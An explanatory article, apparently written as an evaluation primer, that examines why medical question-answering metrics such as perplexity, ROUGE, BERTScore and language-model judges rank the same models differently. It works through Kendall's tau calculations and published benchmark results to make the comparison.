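# Why Medical Question-Answering Metrics Rank the Same Models Differently

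## What does it mean to rank models by medical factuality?

Medical question answering is the task of answering health questions correctly and usefully, whether they come from an exam or a patient. Large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of writing to generate text, now do this for both the public and clinicians. Researchers compare the models by giving each the same questions, scoring the results with an automatic metric, and ranking the models by their average scores. A metric is any rule that turns a model's answers, or the probabilities it assigns to words, into a score. Several metrics are in common use, and they often rank the same models differently.

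Many of these rankings are labelled "factuality". An answer is factual to the extent that its medical statements are true. In *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*, Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025) add that a reader should be able to verify the statements against established clinical knowledge, though they acknowledge that this knowledge is unsettled where guidelines change or experts disagree. By this definition, an answer's factuality does not depend on how much it leaves out.

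### From one question to a place in a ranking

*OLAPH* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a patient who asks what happens after missing a dose of Saxenda, a daily weight-loss drug. It provides a reference answer, which graders accept as correct and compare with the model's answer. A reply must contain five instructions drawn from this reference. The patient should take the missed dose if they remember it the same day, take the next dose as usual the day after, not take an extra dose, not increase the dose to catch up, and contact a healthcare provider if the gap reaches three days.

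Suppose a model replies, "Take it as soon as you remember today, then carry on as normal tomorrow." A grader who looks for the five instructions finds two, so the reply scores 40%. The grader scores each model's replies to every question this way, and the models are ranked by their mean scores. On 201 patient questions, Jeong and colleagues reported mean coverage of 68.2% for Self-BioRAG, 58.2% for Mistral, 51.7% for LLaMA2, 46.1% for Meditron and 38.6% for BioMistral.

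Looking for required statements is one form of claim check, which splits text into single statements and tests each one. Other kinds of metric would treat the same reply quite differently:

- A likelihood score ignores the reply and measures how probable the model finds the reference answer.
- An overlap score, such as ROUGE or BLEU, counts the words and word sequences that the reply shares with the reference.
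- Embedding similarity, such as BERTScore, compares numerical representations of the two texts, so a paraphrase can earn credit.
- A judge score is a grade from another language model.

### One reply, several qualities

Both instructions in the short Saxenda reply are true, so its factuality is high. It is also relevant, because it answers what the patient asked. Its completeness is poor because it omits three of the five instructions. This example measures completeness against a reference answer, as some researchers do. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an answer as incomplete if the missing information could lead a patient to an unsafe decision or delay needed care. The paper also points out that omissions deserve separate attention because other information can contradict a false statement, but a patient gets no signal that something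 is missing.

Safety concerns whether the reply avoids causing harm, and a reply can be unsafe even if it contains no false sentences. A patient who has been off the drug for a week could read the short reply as permission to resume at the old dose, whereas the reference answer includes an instruction to call someone first.

An answer is faithful if a supplied document supports it. If a developer had given the model a leaflet about storing the injection pens and told it to use nothing else, the reply would be unfaithful even if it were true. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way, but *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) calls an answer "faithful" if it contains only information that the reference answer supports.

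A model can rank high on one of these qualities and low on another. *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) tested thirteen model set-ups on patients' questions, counting both the essential statements each answer covered and the reference statements it contradicted. GPT-4 with three worked examples in its prompt came first for coverage, at 67.7%, and seventh for avoiding contradictions. GPT-3.5 with access to retrieved medical documents had the second-fewest contradictions but came eleventh for coverage. It declined to answer 11% of the questions, which reduced its coverage but also helped it avoid contradictions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), a review of scoring schemes, recommends reporting completeness and correctness separately, because high coverage can hide errors.

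### Why free text has no answer key

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this. The model picks a letter, the grader compares it with the key, and accuracy is the share of matches. The marking is exact, but the key may be bad. A physician who reviewed common question sets for *Medmarks* (2026) found an item about dental blade angles whose four options were "A", "B", "C" and "D", along with questions that depended on missing images.

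A free-text answer can be correct in many wordings, and sometimes with different content. Under the marking rules in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians accept correct synonyms and more specific terms, and use the sample answer only as orientation. *HealMed* (2026) also uses its reference answers as guidance and lets a reply omit details that the question does not need. Both approaches rely on the reader's medical judgement, which an automatic metric has to replace.

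In *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering*, Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres and colleagues (2025) built a test by having a language model rewrite Spanish health-service examination questions as open questions. Three reviewers checked a sample and unanimously accepted only 65.8% of the question-answer pairs, mainly because an answer could differ from the official one and still be valid. The team rewrote the questions again and removed 961 that had several valid answers, leaving 2,769, and acceptance rose to 73.6%.

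Question format also affects models' scores. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models averaged 82.3% on 2,576 examination questions with the answer options shown and 50.9% without them. *ROUNDS* (2026) found a smaller drop in diagnosis, from 76.9% to 57.0%. The size of the drop varied between models, which can change their ranking. On one dermatology set in *ROUNDS*, the small model Qwen3-4B scored close to the seven-model average with options (79.0% against 79.7%) but well below it without them (25.0% against 44.3%).

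*EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), by contrast, found that multiple-choice and free-text questions ranked models in much the same order. It tested 23 models in both formats on questions about hospital discharge summaries, with a judge model grading the free text. The rank correlations between formats were 0.88 and 0.89 for its two types of question, where 1 means an identical order. Whether multiple choice can stand in for free text seems to depend on the questions and the models, so it isn't safe to assume either way.

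### The MedLFQA data

Rankings of free-text answers therefore depend heavily on reference answers, and it matters who wrote them. Jeong and colleagues released the MedLFQA dataset with OLAPH, their method for training models to answer better. Other researchers, including Arias-Duart and colleagues, often call the dataset "OLAPH" too. MedLFQA contains 4,948 questions of the kind patients ask, taken from four older collections. Each question comes with a long reference answer and two lists of statements. The "must have" list contains statements an answer needs to be medically accurate, such as all the conditions that rule out a drug, and the "nice to have" list contains supplementary statements, such as other uses of the same drug.

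The two lists come from K-QA, a collection by Manes and colleagues. Physicians at the company K Health spent roughly 400 hours answering 201 real questions. They could use medical references but not language models. A second group, starting from GPT-4's suggestions, split the answers into 1,589 statements and agreed to label 892 of them essential and 697 supplementary.

That work is expensive, and most of MedLFQA was built without it. For 3,981 of its questions, about four-fifths, GPT-4 wrote the reference answer and the statements. Jeong and colleagues defend this with a test in which three medical experts compared GPT-4's answers with the physicians' answers from K-QA. The experts favoured GPT-4 on several criteria, including reasoning and omissions, with a reported agreement of 98 to 99%. But agreement meant only that two of the three experts made the same choice from three options (one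 answer, the other, or a tie). Three people choosing at random would agree by that standard 78% of the time. The test gives some reason to trust GPT-4's references, but it does not show that each one is correct, and a model that writes like GPT-4 may score higher because of the resemblance.

The dataset's own "factuality" score also mixes factuality with completeness, and completeness can dominate. Jeong and colleagues take the percentage of "must have" statements that an answer covers and subtract the percentage of all statements that it contradicts. The short Saxenda reply covers two of the five "must have" statements and contradicts none, so it scores 40. A longer reply might give the first four instructions correctly and then tell the patient to restart alone after a gap of any length. It would cover four of the five and contradict one of six statements in total (the sixth is "nice to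 have"), for a score of about 63. The longer reply would score higher even though it is the only one of the two that contains a false statement.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Kendall's tau is the usual measure of how far two rankings agree. It works on pairs of models. A pair agrees if both rankings put the same model ahead, and disagrees otherwise:

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

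The result ranges from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are identical. The table shows four of the models that Jeong and colleagues tested on the 201 K-QA questions. The second column gives the "factuality" score just described, and the third gives the average of BLEURT and BERTScore, which both measure how similar an answer is in meaning to the reference answer.

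| Model | "Factuality" score | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BioRAG | 33.3 | 56.2 |
| Mistral | 15.8 | 63.7 |
| LLaMA2 | 0.8 | 63.3 |
| Meditron | −10.8 | 62.3 |

Four models make six pairs. Both scores rank Mistral above LLaMA2 and LLaMA2 above Meditron, so they agree on three pairs. Self-BioRAG ranks first on one score and last on the other, so they disagree on the three pairs that include it. Tau is therefore (3 − 3) / 6 = 0, which means the two rankings are unrelated by this measure, even though they differ only in where they place Self-BioRAG.

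Jeong and colleagues also tested BioMistral, which came last on both scores. Including it adds four agreeing pairs and raises tau to (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4, but the disagreement about Self-BioRAG is unchanged. A tau from a handful of models depends a good deal on which models the researchers chose, and one clearly weak model can make two metrics look more compatible than they are.

Tau is also coarse when few models are ranked. Six models form fifteen pairs, so tau is 0.87 with one reversed pair, 0.73 with two and 0.60 with three. *Verify with Caution* (2025) interprets its taus for six systems this way, as one to three ranking errors each. When models tie, researchers often use tau-b, a variant that adjusts the denominator. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, gives the formula.

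Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient calculated on the models' ranks instead of their scores. It penalises a single model's fall of many places more heavily than tau does. For the four models in the table, it is −0.2.

### Agreement about models and agreement about answers

All of this concerns model-level agreement, which is whether two metrics put models in the same order after averaging over questions. Answer-level agreement is whether they give each answer the same score, and it can be quite different. Suppose two metrics score three models on four questions, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

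| Model | Metric | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| A | second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| B | first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| B | second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| C | first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| C | second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

Both metrics rank the models in the order A, B, C, so tau is 1. Yet they agree on only four of the twelve answers, fewer than the six that coin tosses would produce on average. The rankings still match because the disagreements cancel out in the averages. Someone choosing which model to buy could therefore use either metric, but the metrics are not interchangeable for someone trying to stop a bad answer before a patient reads it. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025), a study of answers to patients' questions about their hospital stays, compares the rankings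 produced by metrics with those produced by human judges, which is the comparison relevant to a buyer.

A metric may also pick out the better answers within each model's output and still misplace the models, for example if it consistently scores one model higher for its style. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions with no medical content, reports a similar result. Over 32 questions, ROUGE had a modest average tau of 0.29 with experts' ratings of single answers, and the paper concludes that this agreement does not extend to the ranking of six models. Its own averages show closer agreement than that conclusion suggests, since they reverse only one pair of models. However, three of the six models tie at a ROUGE score of 0.41, so ROUGE cannot rank them against each other.

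## How much do the metrics disagree about the same models?

Arias-Duart and colleagues compared eleven of these metrics on the same models. They tested up to twelve open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some were general-purpose and others had extra medical training. The free-text questions came from nine datasets covering six tasks, including answering patients, recommending treatment and writing clinical notes. The researchers also gave the models multiple-choice tests to find out whether the two kinds of test measure the same ability.

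The eleven metrics cover most of the kinds in use, although none of them checks an answer claim by claim:

- Word perplexity, byte perplexity and bits per byte are likelihood scores.
- BLEU, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L are overlap scores. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that an answer and its reference share in the same order.
- BERTScore, MoverScore and BLEURT measure similarity in meaning.
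- Prometheus is a judge, an open model that its developers trained to grade other models' answers.

### Three groups of metrics

For each dataset, the team correlated the metrics with one another across the models and found roughly the same three groups each time. The likelihood scores formed one group, with correlations above 0.96 on every dataset. Such high correlations are almost inevitable, because byte perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the bits per byte, so the two always put models in the same order, and word perplexity only changes the unit from bytes to words. Overlap and similarity scores formed a second group, with strong correlations throughout, and Prometheus formed the third by itself.

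None of the three groups correlated well with multiple-choice accuracy. Among the smaller models, every free-text metric correlated very weakly with accuracy, though perplexity did slightly better than the rest. Note-taking scores rose a little with accuracy, while summarisation scores fell. Arias-Duart and colleagues suggest that summarising needs little medical knowledge because the source text already contains the information. Accuracy was more closely linked to ratings on Chatbot Arena, a non-medical website where users pick the better of two answers. That link was moderate, and stronger for larger models.

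For the MedLFQA questions, which the paper calls OLAPH, it also plots each model's rank under each metric. The plot's caption includes the phrase "low agreement across metrics". Kendall's tau measures how often two metrics would reverse a choice between two models, which a plot can't show. The taus below for these models are new calculations from the paper's published scores.

### Four rankings of twelve models

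CareQA, the team's own test built from Spanish health-service examinations, suits this comparison because it has both multiple-choice and free-text (CareQA-Open) versions, so a model's accuracy and its free-text scores cover much the same subject matter. The table gives each model's rank, with its score in brackets. Accuracy is for the English multiple-choice questions. Lower is better for perplexity, and higher is better for the rest.

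| Model | Prometheus (judge) | Word perplexity | ROUGE-L | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1 (0.588) | 12 (1,417) | 6 (0.066) | 10 (65.0%) |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 2 (0.492) | 11 (1,392) | 5 (0.067) | 3 (73.3%) |
| Qwen2-7B | 3 (0.462) | 10 (1,024) | 9 (0.057) | 8 (68.0%) |
| Phi-3-medium | 4 (0.319) | 1 (375) | 4 (0.077) | 2 (76.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 (0.313) | 2 (452) | 3 (0.087) | 1 (83.7%) |
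| JSL-MedLlama-3-8B | 6 (0.302) | 5 (534) | 7 (0.060) | 9 (67.2%) |
| BioMistral-MedMNX | 7 (0.240) | 3 (467) | 8 (0.058) | 11 (62.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 (0.227) | 7 (574) | 11 (0.042) | 6 (70.0%) |
| Phi-3-mini | 9 (0.185) | 6 (566) | 10 (0.054) | 5 (70.1%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10 (0.130) | 9 (957) | 1 (0.114) | 4 (72.5%) |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 11 (0.105) | 4 (489) | 12 (0.027) | 7 (68.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 12 (0.088) | 8 (908) | 2 (0.098) | 12 (60.7%) |

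A different model ranks first in each column. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so two unrelated rankings would agree on about 33 of them. Perplexity and the judge agree on 29 (tau −0.12), the judge and ROUGE-L on 36 (tau 0.09), and perplexity and ROUGE-L on 31 (tau −0.06). Accuracy agrees only slightly more with each of them, with a tau of 0.15 against perplexity and 0.12 against both the judge and ROUGE-L. All of these values are near zero, and twelve models are too few to interpret the differences between them.

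Yi-1.5-9B ranks first by judge score and last by perplexity, with a middling ROUGE-L score and the third-lowest accuracy. The top three models by judge score are the bottom three by perplexity, in reverse order. This is possible because perplexity does not depend on the answers a model writes. It measures how well the model predicts the examiners' wording, and a model can predict that wording poorly while writing answers that the judge rates highly.

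Mistral-7B shows the opposite pattern, ranking last by both judge score and accuracy but second by ROUGE-L. Someone choosing by ROUGE-L alone would shortlist it despite its last place on the other two measures. The margins are sizable in both cases. Yi-1.5-9B leads the judge ranking by almost 0.1, and the published standard errors for these judge scores are below 0.01.

Phi-3-medium and Llama-3.1-70B rank in the top five on all four metrics, so a reader who wants a safe choice could pick either. Including them also makes perplexity look more compatible with the other metrics. Without them, the tau between perplexity and the judge falls from −0.12 to −0.38, and the tau between perplexity and ROUGE-L falls from −0.06 to −0.33. Among the other ten models, a better perplexity tends to go with a worse score on both.

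### The same models on other questions

CareQA-Open may be an unusual dataset, because its reference answers are often only a few words long ("Four weeks", for example), which leaves little for an overlap score to match. Arias-Duart and colleagues also scored the twelve models on MedText, a set of cases that ask for a diagnosis and treatment. The paper's tables give no Prometheus scores for OLAPH. The OLAPH figures here cover eleven models, without Llama-3.1-70B, because the paper gives it no score on relaxed perplexity, a metric described below.

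| Pair of metrics | CareQA-Open | MedText | OLAPH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word perplexity and judge | −0.12 | −0.18 | not available |
| Judge and ROUGE-L | 0.09 | −0.03 | not available |
| Word perplexity and ROUGE-L | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| ROUGE-L and BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

On MedText, as on CareQA, the three kinds of metric give nearly unrelated rankings, and the Yi models take the top two places by judge score and the bottom two by perplexity. Unlike on CareQA, Yi-1.5-34B also comes first by ROUGE-L, so only perplexity ranks it low.

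The last row supports the paper's grouping of overlap with similarity scores, except on CareQA-Open. On OLAPH, ROUGE-L and BERTScore rank the eleven models in the same order apart from one tie. On CareQA-Open they agree much less, mostly because Llama-3.1-70B drops from third by ROUGE-L to eleventh by BERTScore and Mixtral drops from first to seventh. The BERTScores on CareQA-Open look odd because they range from 0.293 to 0.841, whereas all twelve on MedText lie between 0.843 and 0.870. A faulty run could explain the disagreement at least as well as a real difference between the metrics.

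Arias-Duart and colleagues also report that no metric gave consistently similar results across datasets. The tau between the CareQA-Open and MedText rankings is 0.58 for perplexity, 0.45 for the judge, and 0.39 for ROUGE-L. Changing the questions therefore reorders the models a fair amount, but changing the kind of metric reorders them more. A developer who knows a model's judge ranking on CareQA-Open can roughly guess its judge ranking on MedText, but has almost no basis for guessing its perplexity ranking on CareQA-Open.

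The OLAPH comparison adds relaxed perplexity, a metric that Arias-Duart and colleagues designed to measure factuality. It credits a model for reaching the reference statement at any point in its answer, not only at the start. Its tau is −0.09 with ROUGE-L and 0.16 with ordinary word perplexity, so it ranks the models in yet another order. Mixtral comes last by both word perplexity and ROUGE-L but second by relaxed perplexity. JSL-MedLlama-3-8B, a medically trained model, rises from seventh on both of the other metrics to first. The paper notes that relaxed perplexity gives better scores to medically trained models. That holds for JSL-MedLlama and less clearly for the other two, Llama3-Med42 and BioMistral-MedMNX, which come fourth and seventh. Favouring these models is a strength only if they are more factual, which none of these scores can show.

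### An earlier comparison with examination accuracy

The weak relationship with multiple-choice accuracy also appears in models other than these twelve. *M-QALM* (Subramanian, Schlegel and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 older open models on 16 multiple-choice and 6 free-text datasets. It scored the free text with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and METEOR, an overlap score that also credits synonyms and different forms of the same word.

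In *M-QALM*, the fifteen models' average free-text scores have taus with multiple-choice accuracy of 0.05 for ROUGE-L, 0.10 for BERTScore and −0.05 for METEOR. Flan-T5 (11B), a general-purpose model, had the highest accuracy, at 56.5%, but came ninth by BERTScore and fourteenth by both ROUGE-L and METEOR. Part of this gap may come from the questions, since the free-text datasets cover different material from the multiple-choice ones. The two question sets in CareQA differ less in material, yet its taus with accuracy are only slightly higher.

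The *M-QALM* scores also show that two metrics of the same kind can rank models differently. ROUGE-L and METEOR both count shared words, but ROUGE-L has a tau of only 0.13 with METEOR, compared with 0.71 with BERTScore. PMC-LLaMA, a model with medical training, is first by ROUGE-L but ninth by METEOR, where LLaMA 2-chat (13B) is first. *M-QALM* included METEOR because earlier work had found that it matched human judgements of free-text answers better than other metrics did. A paper that reported only "an overlap score" would omit which metric it used, and that choice largely decides the order of the models.

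### Newer models

The models discussed so far are all old by the standards of late 2026. Two 2026 studies score newer models using BERTScore, a judge model and human raters, so we can check whether the metrics still disagree.

*Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on Arabic examination questions rewritten as open questions. The models were instructed to answer with a short medical term or phrase. GPT-5.2 marked each answer correct or incorrect against the reference. To check its marking, the researchers drew 100 questions at random, which gave 1,800 answers across the 18 models. Two final-year medical students independently marked all but the 54 answers that matched the reference exactly. The students also flagged about 6% of the reference answers as wrong.

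The judge and the students ranked the models in nearly the same order. The paper reports a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between them, and 0.72 between BERTScore and the students. The corresponding taus, calculated here from the published scores, are 0.92 and 0.49. But the judge was a poor guide to how often a model was right, because it accepted far fewer answers than the students did. The students accepted 84% of GPT-5.2's answers and 50% of Mistral-Small's, while the judge accepted 62% and 26%.

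BERTScore ranked some models very differently from the students. Meditron-3-70B, a medically trained model, was seventh in the students' ranking and sixteenth in BERTScore's. The two rankings agreed much more on the order of the students' top nine models, with a tau of 0.54, than on the order of the other nine, where a tau of 0.03 indicates almost no agreement.

*BanTMedQA* (Ahmed, Sayeedi et al., 2026) compared eight models on questions that people in Bangladesh had posted in public Facebook groups. General practitioners wrote the reference answers. The models received each question in Standard Bangla, in Bangla written in the Latin alphabet, and in English. They always had to answer in English, so that only the form of the question changed. GPT-4.1 Mini judged each answer against the reference.

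The next table gives the taus for both studies. The second row comes from a separate test in the Arabic study, where models supplied the doctor's last reply in a conversation with a patient.

| Test | Models | BERTScore and judge | BERTScore and people | Judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic short answers | 18 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Arabic dialogue | 18 | 0.40 | not available | not available |
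| Bangla, Latin alphabet | 8 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Standard Bangla | 8 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| English | 8 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

These values are well above the near-zero taus for the models that Arias-Duart and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that the models in the Arabic test differed more in ability. The share of answers that the students accepted ranged from 6.5% to 87.5% across models, and almost any metric can separate models that far apart. On CareQA, eleven of the twelve models had accuracies between 61% and 77%. The Arabic prompt may also have raised the tau by making every model answer in the same short form, which left fewer differences of style to affect BERTScore. The tau was lower in the dialogue test, where models wrote up to three sentences.

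In Standard Bangla, the agreement between BERTScore and the human scores depends on two weak models. LLaVA-Med and Llama-3.2-11B take the last two places by BERTScore, the judge's scores and the human scores. Without them, the tau between BERTScore and the human scores falls from 0.43 to −0.07. The other six include the models that someone would seriously consider, and each measure ranks a different one first. Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, leads by BERTScore, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads by the judge's scores. Gemini 3 Flash leads by the human scores but is sixth of the eight by BERTScore.

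When the questions were in the Latin alphabet, however, BERTScore ranked all eight models in the same order as the human scores did, and the judge did slightly worse. A researcher who had validated BERTScore on that version alone could have reported perfect agreement with the human ranking. Eight models are too few for either result to show much about how BERTScore would do on a new dataset.

Among recent models, the starkest disagreement is over GPT-5.2 in the Arabic dialogue test. It came first by judge score, with 85% of its replies marked correct, but fifteenth of 18 by BERTScore. The top fifteen models' BERTScores were within 2.1 points of each other, so tiny differences decided most of that ranking. The judge checked whether a reply reached the clinical conclusion that a physician had set for the case, while BERTScore compared the reply's wording with a physician's own reply.

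### Before and after training

The choice of metric can also change which version of a single model looks better. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* describes five versions of Mistral-Small, each trained on Arabic medical questions by adjusting a different range of layers. On the dialogue test, all five versions scored higher than the original model according to the judge but lower on BERTScore. In the most extreme case, the share of replies that the judge marked correct rose from 44% to 76% while BERTScore fell from 58.4 to 48.3.

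A developer relying on BERTScore would have discarded all five versions, and that might have been partly justified. The researchers found that the replies were short and often mixed languages, and thought they probably communicated poorly even where the medicine was right. The judge's instructions were not to penalise a switch into English, so its scores could not reflect that kind of language mixing.

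Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Metrics Disagree*, report a conflict in the opposite direction. They trained Llama-2-7B on conversations between doctors and patients. On 84 conversations, the trained model scored higher than the original on all five overlap metrics, with ROUGE-L rising from 0.170 to 0.206. GPT-4 then graded 20 answers from each model, and the original averaged slightly higher on accuracy, relevance, helpfulness and comprehensiveness.

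The evidence for disagreement is weaker than the paper's phrase "profound disagreement" suggests. The overlap metrics showed a difference between the two models, but none of the four gaps in the judge's scores, based on only 20 questions, was statistically significant. The largest gap was in comprehensiveness, at 3.55 against 3.30 out of 5 (p = 0.40), while accuracy was 2.80 against 2.65 (p = 0.69). Although the paper was published recently, the manuscript is dated April 2024 and compares only one pair of models, so it adds nothing about how metrics rank the models of 2026.

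### How far the finding extends

The evidence for recent models mostly concerns BERTScore and judges. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) reports overlap scores for five small models. Gemma 3 12B had the lowest ROUGE-L score on one dataset and the highest judge score of any open model. None of these newer comparisons ranks models by the perplexity of the reference answers, so they can't show whether perplexity and the judge still conflict, which was the sharpest disagreement in the older results.

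These studies also don't compare metrics on the newest models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) includes eight models from a later generation, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answering 620 clinical questions. It varies the judge, the scoring instructions and whether the judge knows which model wrote each answer. This can reveal disagreement among judges, but the paper doesn't compare a judge's ranking with one from a different kind of metric. None of these studies tests whether the choice of metric still changes the ranking of models from that generation, as it did for the twelve open models.

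## What do likelihood scores measure?

A likelihood score depends on how strongly a model expects the reference answer, not on the answer the model would write itself.

### From token probabilities to a score

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At every point in a text, a model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers can use these probabilities to score a reference answer:

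1. They give the model the question.
2. They record the probability that the model assigns to the first token of the reference answer, even if the model considers another token more likely.
3. They add that token to the text, record the probability of the second token, and continue to the end of the answer.
4. They take the logarithm of each probability and add the logarithms together.

The total is the log-likelihood of the answer. Longer answers have lower totals, because each extra token makes an exact match less probable, so researchers divide by length. For an answer of N tokens with probabilities p1 to pN:

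perplexity = exp(−(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N)

bits per byte = −(log2 p1 + log2 p2 + … + log2 pN) / number of bytes in the answer

A byte is a unit of computer storage. In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark takes up one.

One question in CareQA-Open asks for the minimum interval between two attenuated vaccines, and the reference answer is "Four weeks." Suppose a model splits this into three tokens and gives them these invented probabilities:

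| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm | Bits (−log2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.25 | −1.386 | 2.00 |
| weeks | 0.80 | −0.223 | 0.32 |
| . | 0.50 | −0.693 | 1.00 |
| Whole answer | 0.10 | −2.303 | 3.32 |

The perplexity is exp(2.303 / 3), or 2.15, so the model's average uncertainty at each step was about that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. The answer has 11 bytes, so its score is 3.32 bits / 11, or 0.30 bits per byte. Lower is better for both measures.

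### Why the unit matters

Suppose a second model also gives the whole answer a probability of 0.10, but its tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) splits "Four" into two pieces. The answer then has four tokens, and its perplexity falls to 1.78. The second model looks better even though both models gave the answer the same probability. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a forum post, warns that tokenizer differences systematically distort comparisons.

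The remedy is to divide by the number of words or bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The answer has two words and 11 bytes for every model, so both models have a word perplexity of 3.16 and need 0.30 bits per byte. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* is the guide to a tool that compares two models this way. Each model processes the text with its own tokenizer, and the tool then maps the results onto the bytes.

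Word perplexity makes the gaps between models look much larger than bits per byte does. On CareQA-Open, Yi-1.5-9B scored 22% higher than Phi-3-medium in bits per byte (1.54 against 1.26), but its word perplexity was almost four times as high. This is because word perplexity is 2 raised to the number of bits per word, and the average word in those answers is about 6.8 bytes long, including the space.

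How researchers average over questions can change the ranking. UK AISI's *Perplexity*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, offers the option of weighting each token equally, so that long answers count for more, or weighting each answer equally. Suppose a test has two reference answers, one of 2 words and one of 98. Model X has word perplexities of 4 on the short answer and 9 on the long one, while model Y has 16 and 8. Y has the lower, and therefore better, overall perplexity if every word counts equally (8.1 to X's 8.9), but X does if every answer counts equally (6.0 to Y's 11.3).

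### Did the models see the questions?

Arias-Duart and colleagues built their tests for the Language Model Evaluation Harness, free software from the research group EleutherAI. According to its documentation, *LM Base Class*, the harness can compute a log-likelihood in two ways. It can give the model a question and score only the answer, or it can score a piece of text with nothing before it. The three likelihood scores that Arias-Duart and colleagues report are word perplexity, byte perplexity and bits per byte. A copy of the harness's code on Hugging Face computes all three the second way, so the models may have had to predict the reference answers without seeing the questions.

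Likelihood scores would be a much poorer test of medical knowledge if the model didn't see the question. Without it, "Four weeks" is no more correct than "Six weeks", and a high likelihood for either shows only that the phrase is common. A missing question would fit the high word perplexities on CareQA-Open, but very short answers are hard to predict even with the question. Researchers can also write harness tasks that supply the question in another way, so the names of the scores don't establish whether the model saw it.

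### Wording and training

Even when a model is given the question, its score depends on how the reference answer is worded. Another CareQA-Open question asks for the most probable diagnosis for a patient with muscle pain, dilated pupils and watering eyes. The reference answer is "Opioid abstinence", probably a literal translation from the Spanish examination. Doctors writing in English would normally call it opioid withdrawal. A model could identify the condition correctly, put most of its probability on "withdrawal", and score badly.

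Likelihood scores also depend on the form of the answer. A model that usually replies in full sentences might begin with "The recommended minimum interval is" and so give a low probability to "Four" as the first word. Models learn such habits during instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches them to follow requests. Tuning can therefore make a terse reference answer less likely without changing what the model knows about vaccines. Arias-Duart and colleagues acknowledge that tuning can greatly affect perplexity. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* recommends this kind of scoring especially for base models, which have not been instruction-tuned.

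Chat models are also trained on conversations with special markers around each turn. Arias-Duart and colleagues left these markers out of all their tests after finding that the markers improved free-text results but lowered multiple-choice ones. UK AISI also advises against using them in likelihood scoring because they distort the probabilities. The drawback of omitting them is that a chat model is then tested on text in a different format from the one its developers tuned it on.

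This could help explain why the two Yi models, both chat versions, had poor perplexities on CareQA-Open but high judge scores. But none of the twelve models appears in both a tuned and an untuned version, so the results can't show how much tuning contributed.

A model may also score better on text from a familiar source. Pico LM's *Perplexity Metric*, a guide to a perplexity calculator, warns that scores depend heavily on a model's training text and so aren't comparable between models. This may matter for MedLFQA, where most of the reference answers come from GPT-4. Phi-3-medium (5.6) and Phi-3-mini (6.0) have the two lowest word perplexities on that dataset, and Microsoft trained both partly on text written by other language models. Perplexity can't show whether their low scores reflect medical knowledge or just familiarity with that style of writing.

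### Adding false alternatives

Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model gives a true statement a higher probability than a false one. The model in the vaccine example could have given "Six weeks" a higher probability than "Four weeks" and still had the same perplexity.

*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) added that comparison. Its test, FACTOR, takes a true sentence and the text before it from a source such as Wikipedia, and adds three false versions of the sentence. The language model InstructGPT wrote the false versions by making small edits, such as changing the year a judge took office. A model passes if it gives the true sentence a higher average log-probability per token than each false one. The four sentences are worded almost identically, so an unfamiliar style should lower all their scores by similar amounts.

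The researchers tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families. On Wikipedia text, models with lower perplexity usually had higher FACTOR accuracy, but in some pairs the model with lower perplexity had lower accuracy. GPT-J-6B had slightly lower perplexity than OPT-66B (7.4 against 7.6) but also lower accuracy (53.5% against 57.7%). GPT-Neo-2.7B had clearly lower perplexity than OPT-2.7B (9.0 against 10.1), though their accuracies were too close to separate the two models (46.3% and 46.6%).

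To find out which score was the better guide, Muhlgay and colleagues had GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B continue sentences from the point where the true and false versions diverged. They checked about 1,200 continuations by hand. More than half didn't address the fact in question. Of the rest, after weighting to match the full test, 38.8% of OPT-66B's were true, compared with 24.8% of GPT-J-6B's. OPT-66B, the more factual model, had the better FACTOR score but the worse perplexity. The researchers compared only this pair of models, which they chose because the two scores ranked them differently, and the text wasn't medical.

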